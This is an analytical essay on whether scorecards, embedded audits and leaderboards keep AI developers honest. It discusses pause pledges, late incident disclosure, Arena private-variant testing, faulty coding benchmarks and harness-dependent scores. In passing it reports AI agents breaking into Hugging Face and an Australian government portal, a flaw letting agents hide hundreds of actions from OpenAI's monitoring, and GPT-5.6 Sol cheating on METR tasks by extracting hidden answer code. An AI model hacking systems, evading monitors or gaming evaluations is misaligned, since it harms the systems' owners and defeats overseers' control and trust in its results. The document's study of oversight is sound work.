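Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

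The main argument for such a change is that one company's pause doesn't stop the others. If less careful rivals overtake it, the company loses influence over how the technology develops, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic's later position fits this reasoning. In 2026, it and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-funded companies in different countries stopped together, on terms that everyone could verify.

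One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Critics of these conditional pledges worry that if each company's precautions depend on what its rivals do, they can all lower their standards together without any company breaking a promise.

Anthropic didn't hide the change, so the change is hard to call a lie. In Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's model of promise-keeping, a firm makes a promise and then immediately keeps or breaks it. But a pledge to pause may not require anything for years, and the company can withdraw it in the meantime. A company that withdrew every promise shortly before it became burdensome would have a perfect record without ever pausing. The public should therefore trust such a promise only as far as withdrawing it would hurt the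 company.

The scorecards reflected the change late and only slightly. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent for Anthropic is based on the May 2025 policy, which still contained the old pledge. The Future of Life Institute criticised the change in July 2026, more than four months after it took effect, and recommended reversing it. Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest of the nine companies.

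That may be a fair result. The experts considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited the outside reviews of its risk reports, so other strengths may have offset the lost pledge. But a reader who saw only the grade wouldn't know that Anthropic had dropped an important promise. A dated list of promises could have shown the change within a day, giving the old and new wording and the company's reasons. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about frameworks in general. Without a log of changes and explanations, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

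### An incident reported three months late

In June 2026, OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government in September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that companies admitted after that break-in.

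The AI Safety Index published in July gave OpenAI a C for current harms, a domain that includes its record on safety incidents. The experts couldn't have considered the Medicare case because OpenAI hadn't yet reported it. On 2 December, more than two months after the disclosure, the July edition was still the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's website.

Whether the delay reflects badly on OpenAI's honesty depends on when its staff learned of the access. They reported it promptly if they discovered it in September while going through old logs, but they kept quiet for about three months if they knew in June. A scorecard would need to record when the incident happened, when the company learned of it, when it told the authorities and when the public heard. The date the company learned of it is the most revealing, but an outsider can usually get it only from the company.

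OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that its goal was to respond to incidents "in a rapid, coordinated way". That goal is too vague to test, and it concerns how OpenAI responds rather than whom it tells. Raters could have checked a promise to notify the affected party within a fixed number of days after discovery.

A company can lower its grade in the AI Safety Index by reporting an incident. If the indicators within each domain are weighted equally, incident reporting makes up 1.7 per cent of the overall grade and the incidents themselves make up 1.9 per cent. A company that revealed a hidden incident, and gained as many marks for reporting it as it lost for the harm, would therefore get a slightly lower grade than if it had kept quiet. The expert graders can avoid this result because they choose their own weights and consider how well a company responded, but the published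 method doesn't ensure that they do.

A lawsuit may help raters estimate what share of incidents becomes public. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court established which of these alleged incidents happened, researchers could compare that list with what OpenAI had disclosed at the time.

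### Who appoints the auditors

An auditor with access to a company's systems can find things that no scorecard based on public documents would include. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI, where they had access to internal code and documents and some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

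The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups had no independent right to reveal what it removed. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models and other private information, but METR could publish only the private information they approved. METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically, not timed to product launches.

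Laws could make audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety precautions, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither version would have required developers to be audited.

In the reporting game, a company stayed honest only if it expected somewhat more than three ratings. Yearly audits of similar accuracy would therefore mainly influence managers who expected to stay in their jobs for more than three years. The developer will probably know when each audit is due, so the audit would also have to examine the whole year's conduct.

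On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that isn't legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would host outside evaluators with the same level of access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of these principles was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

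The agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time or staff | Some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
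| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two assessments | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No published term | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

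Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, over who takes part. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about OpenAI might well stay silent.

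OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks highly of the four groups. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the White House accord, but not that it meets Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right about the published terms, though a later phase could still meet the promise. A scorecard could record this sort of promise well, because anyone could compare its wording with the terms published about nine weeks later.

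Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes, as an improvement on the summer pilot, a right for Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without such a right, readers may not know when a finding has been left out of a report. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of having a serious flaw, auditors always find it, and the developer gets it removed from the public report four times in five. If readers can't tell that anything is missing, a clean report should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

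Now suppose the developer has the same power to censor the report, but the auditors can say that it removed something. Suppose also that developers without a serious flaw remove material too, such as trade secrets, 30 per cent of the time. A report that mentions no flaw then rules out a serious one if nothing was removed, but raises the chance of one to 73 per cent if something was.

Payment is another concern. According to the AI Safety Index, fees from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of some external testing. The audit reform in Gujarat addressed this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. OpenAI signs a separate agreement with each assessor in its programme, so an assessor that wants another contract may hesitate to embarrass the company, even without pressure from it.

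### Whether grades have changed conduct

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". There is some evidence that such pressure makes companies disclose more. Between the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023 and May 2024, the eight developers that appeared in both gained an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50, while OpenAI gained only 1.

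But the researchers looked for public information themselves for the first edition and asked developers to submit reports for the second, so some of the gain may have come from companies pointing to information they had already published. The fall to an average of 40 in the third edition also suggests that any improvement was fragile, although the new indicators and companies make the comparison unreliable.

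The AI Safety Index offers mixed evidence on whether grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and published a fuller safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also expanded theirs, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching, so they might have done this without being graded. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause during the same period. xAI, whose grade fell from D to F, failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began.

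None of this shows that a scorecard has made an AI developer more honest. No study has compared graded developers with similar ungraded ones, as the Gujarat experiment did with polluting plants. A good comparison group would be hard to find because there are so few leading developers. Researchers could instead compare how much each company discloses about different subjects. If developers began to disclose more about subjects the transparency index had just added than about similar ones it left out, the index would be the likely cause. To learn about honesty, researchers would also need to check whether the new disclosures were true.

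## Can leaderboards support a reputation for honest reporting?

A leaderboard ranks AI models by capability, and a dishonest company may well have the most capable one, so the scores themselves are not evidence of honesty. But developers often influence which version of a model the rater tests, how many times and with what settings, and they quote the scores in their announcements. How a developer obtains and reports its scores is therefore evidence about its honesty. An honest report would give a score for the product customers can use, state the test conditions and mention any worse attempts.

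### How votes become ratings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if visitors cast them before seeing the models' names.

Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength s, and model i beats model j with probability

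sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

If A has a strength of 16 and B has 9, A should win 16 votes in 25, or 64 per cent. A model's score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant, so A leads B by 100 points. If B also wins 64 per cent of its votes against C, it leads C by another 100 points. A should then beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Real votes aren't this consistent, so the operators choose the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

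These scores are noisy. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points, which falls to about 6 after 3,000 votes.

The method also assumes that people vote sincerely. Researchers have studied whether someone could recognise a model by its style and keep voting for it. If a model has won half of 3,000 votes, adding 100 false wins would raise its score by about 11 points. Hiding the models' names isn't a complete defence, but operators can also limit how often each person votes and look for suspicious patterns.

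### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also raise its score, even when every vote is sincere, by testing several variants of a model in private and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. Each error has a 93.3 per cent chance of being below 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance that all ten are below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about one-half. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score.

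| Variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | Gain in points with 1,000 votes each | Gain in points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. It had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The study used about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked its operators why one of its models appeared in so few comparisons.

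LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had described an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena replied that any developer could test variants and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Under those rules, the operators, then called LMSYS, tested such models under anonymous labels and gave the results to the developer privately (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording hadn't made this clear.

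The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text. If scores are normally distributed, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the sampling error in the table. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

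Much of this disagreement depends on why the variants' scores differ. If they differ only by luck, the gain is modest and shrinks as new votes arrive. If voters really prefer some variants, the developer can choose one of those, and the advantage lasts. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a developer whose models are weaker on average can overtake one that submits a single model, which is also true. This lasting advantage isn't dishonest if customers get the chosen variant, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which developer generally builds better models.

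Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them could easily be chance. But a developer that always publishes the higher of two such scores will still overstate its model's quality on average.

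Private testing also gives developers data, because each comparison shows them what a real user asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena answers that this doesn't show the model would gain as much with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. ArenaHard's results usually agree closely with Arena's, but they may not for a model trained on Arena data.

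### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta announced a strong Arena result for a model listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which wasn't the version the public could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, which showed that it consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, when the operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A post quoted there put it in 32nd place.

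Meta could say that it had broken no explicit rule. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly. But Meta gave no indication on the leaderboard that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

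Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so it's unclear how much of this he saw himself.

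A rater who checked only whether the votes were real and the score was correct would have found nothing wrong. The score was misleading as a measure of the product, so a rater judging a developer's honesty has to compare the model that earned the score with the one the developer offers.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated on 30 April, sets conditions for listing a model shortly before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and must release it within two weeks of the score's publication. If Arena finds that the released model differs from the one it tested, it removes the score until it can test the public version. Outsiders can now check a specific promise instead of relying on an impression.

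Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes were collected before the model's release, and keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent publication. Arena has published its ranking code and keeps a public list of models it has retired from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators had officially retired only 47.

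But developers may still test private variants and receive the results privately from Arena. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The 2026 rules require neither. Arena may have a financial reason to accommodate large developers, because it supports itself partly by selling evaluations to the laboratories it ranks.

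### Tests with wrong answers

Scores can also mislead when the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

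That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a model that solved every sound problem would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for real improvement.

OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of certain test problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Since the problems come from public code that many developers use for training, these findings don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the test. They do mean that a company can report its score accurately and still give a false idea of what its model can do.

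The audit was better suited to finding tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then found faults there too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigators using AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

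The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests covered only part of the requested change. Models may have passed others by copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this.

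### One model, several scores

Even a sound set of tasks can produce very different scores when test conditions change. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game and controls, among other things, what information the model keeps between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features designed by the developer. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

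OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI said these settings better matched its own products, which is a fair reason for a customer to care about the higher score. But someone comparing developers needs the same conditions for each, and the Standard harness provides those.

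ARC Prize labels the two results separately, but other people sometimes repeat the numbers without the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widespread comparison between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

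ARC Prize made other choices that readers might miss. It tried six levels of reasoning effort and highlighted the best score from each harness. Choosing the best score hardly matters with the adapter, where the six scores average 98.3 per cent. ARC Prize's testing policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet every listed Astra run cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may have changed the limit without updating the policy, but readers can't tell from the policy which rule it applied.

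Raters also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long tasks take humans when the model succeeds at half of them. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
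|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide range in the second row. A developer free to choose a method after seeing the results could accurately report a time horizon 24 times as long as the standard one. METR prevented this by publishing all three figures. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

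### What each remedy would fix

No single rule would remove all these distortions.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Choosing the settings or scoring method after seeing the result | Private trials before registration | A poor choice is harder to correct |
| Publishing all runs | Showing only the best result | Runs that the rater never sees | Competitors learn about unreleased models |
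| Held-out tasks | Training on the answers | Selective publication and differences in harness | Outsiders can't check the tasks for faults |
| Independent reruns | Claims that others can't reproduce | Faults in the test itself | Money and access to the model |

Registration would have been useful for METR's measurement, where the treatment of cheating made a large difference. But a developer and rater who had registered ARC-AGI-3's original harness would have committed to discarding the model's reasoning. They could still report a second result with better settings if they labelled it a later addition. Registration does little to stop a developer from testing 27 variants first and registering the best one.

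Publishing every run would expose that choice, and publishing even just the number of variants would help readers allow for luck. If the operator wants to keep unreleased models private, it can collect new votes for the chosen model and discard the old ones. Mixing old and new votes is less effective: with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, for example, a lucky gain of 10 points would shrink only to 6. No leaderboard can publish tests that a developer ran on its own computers, so the record would still omit some failures, just as a seller's score omits undetected lies.

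ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain its held-out questions, and it releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year because some questions could still leak. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in two public benchmarks. Hiding the exact questions doesn't prevent a developer from training for their general style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though new prompts arrive there every day.

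Independent reruns test the developer's claim most directly. Reiter (2025) describes one by Alejandro Cuadron, who got a much lower SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's o1 than the company had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to adjustments by OpenAI that might be justifiable but made comparisons with other models meaningless. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety says it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own coding program. But reruns can be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve listed runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total at retail prices.

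A rerun under the wrong conditions can also make honest developers look dishonest. Suppose a rater gives a bad rating whenever its own result is more than two standard errors (of the difference between the two scores) below the developer's claim. An honest developer then gets a bad rating 2.3 per cent of the time, while a developer that inflates its score by three standard errors gets one 84 per cent of the time, or 37 times as often. In the reporting game, that ratio would allow a ceiling of 1.97.

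Suppose the rater uses an unsuitable harness that lowers every model's score by two standard errors. Honest developers then get bad ratings half the time and dishonest ones almost always, so the ratio of the dishonest rate to the honest rate falls to just under 2. With the reporting game's payoffs, that ratio is too low for the threat of lost trust to keep any developer honest, however patient.
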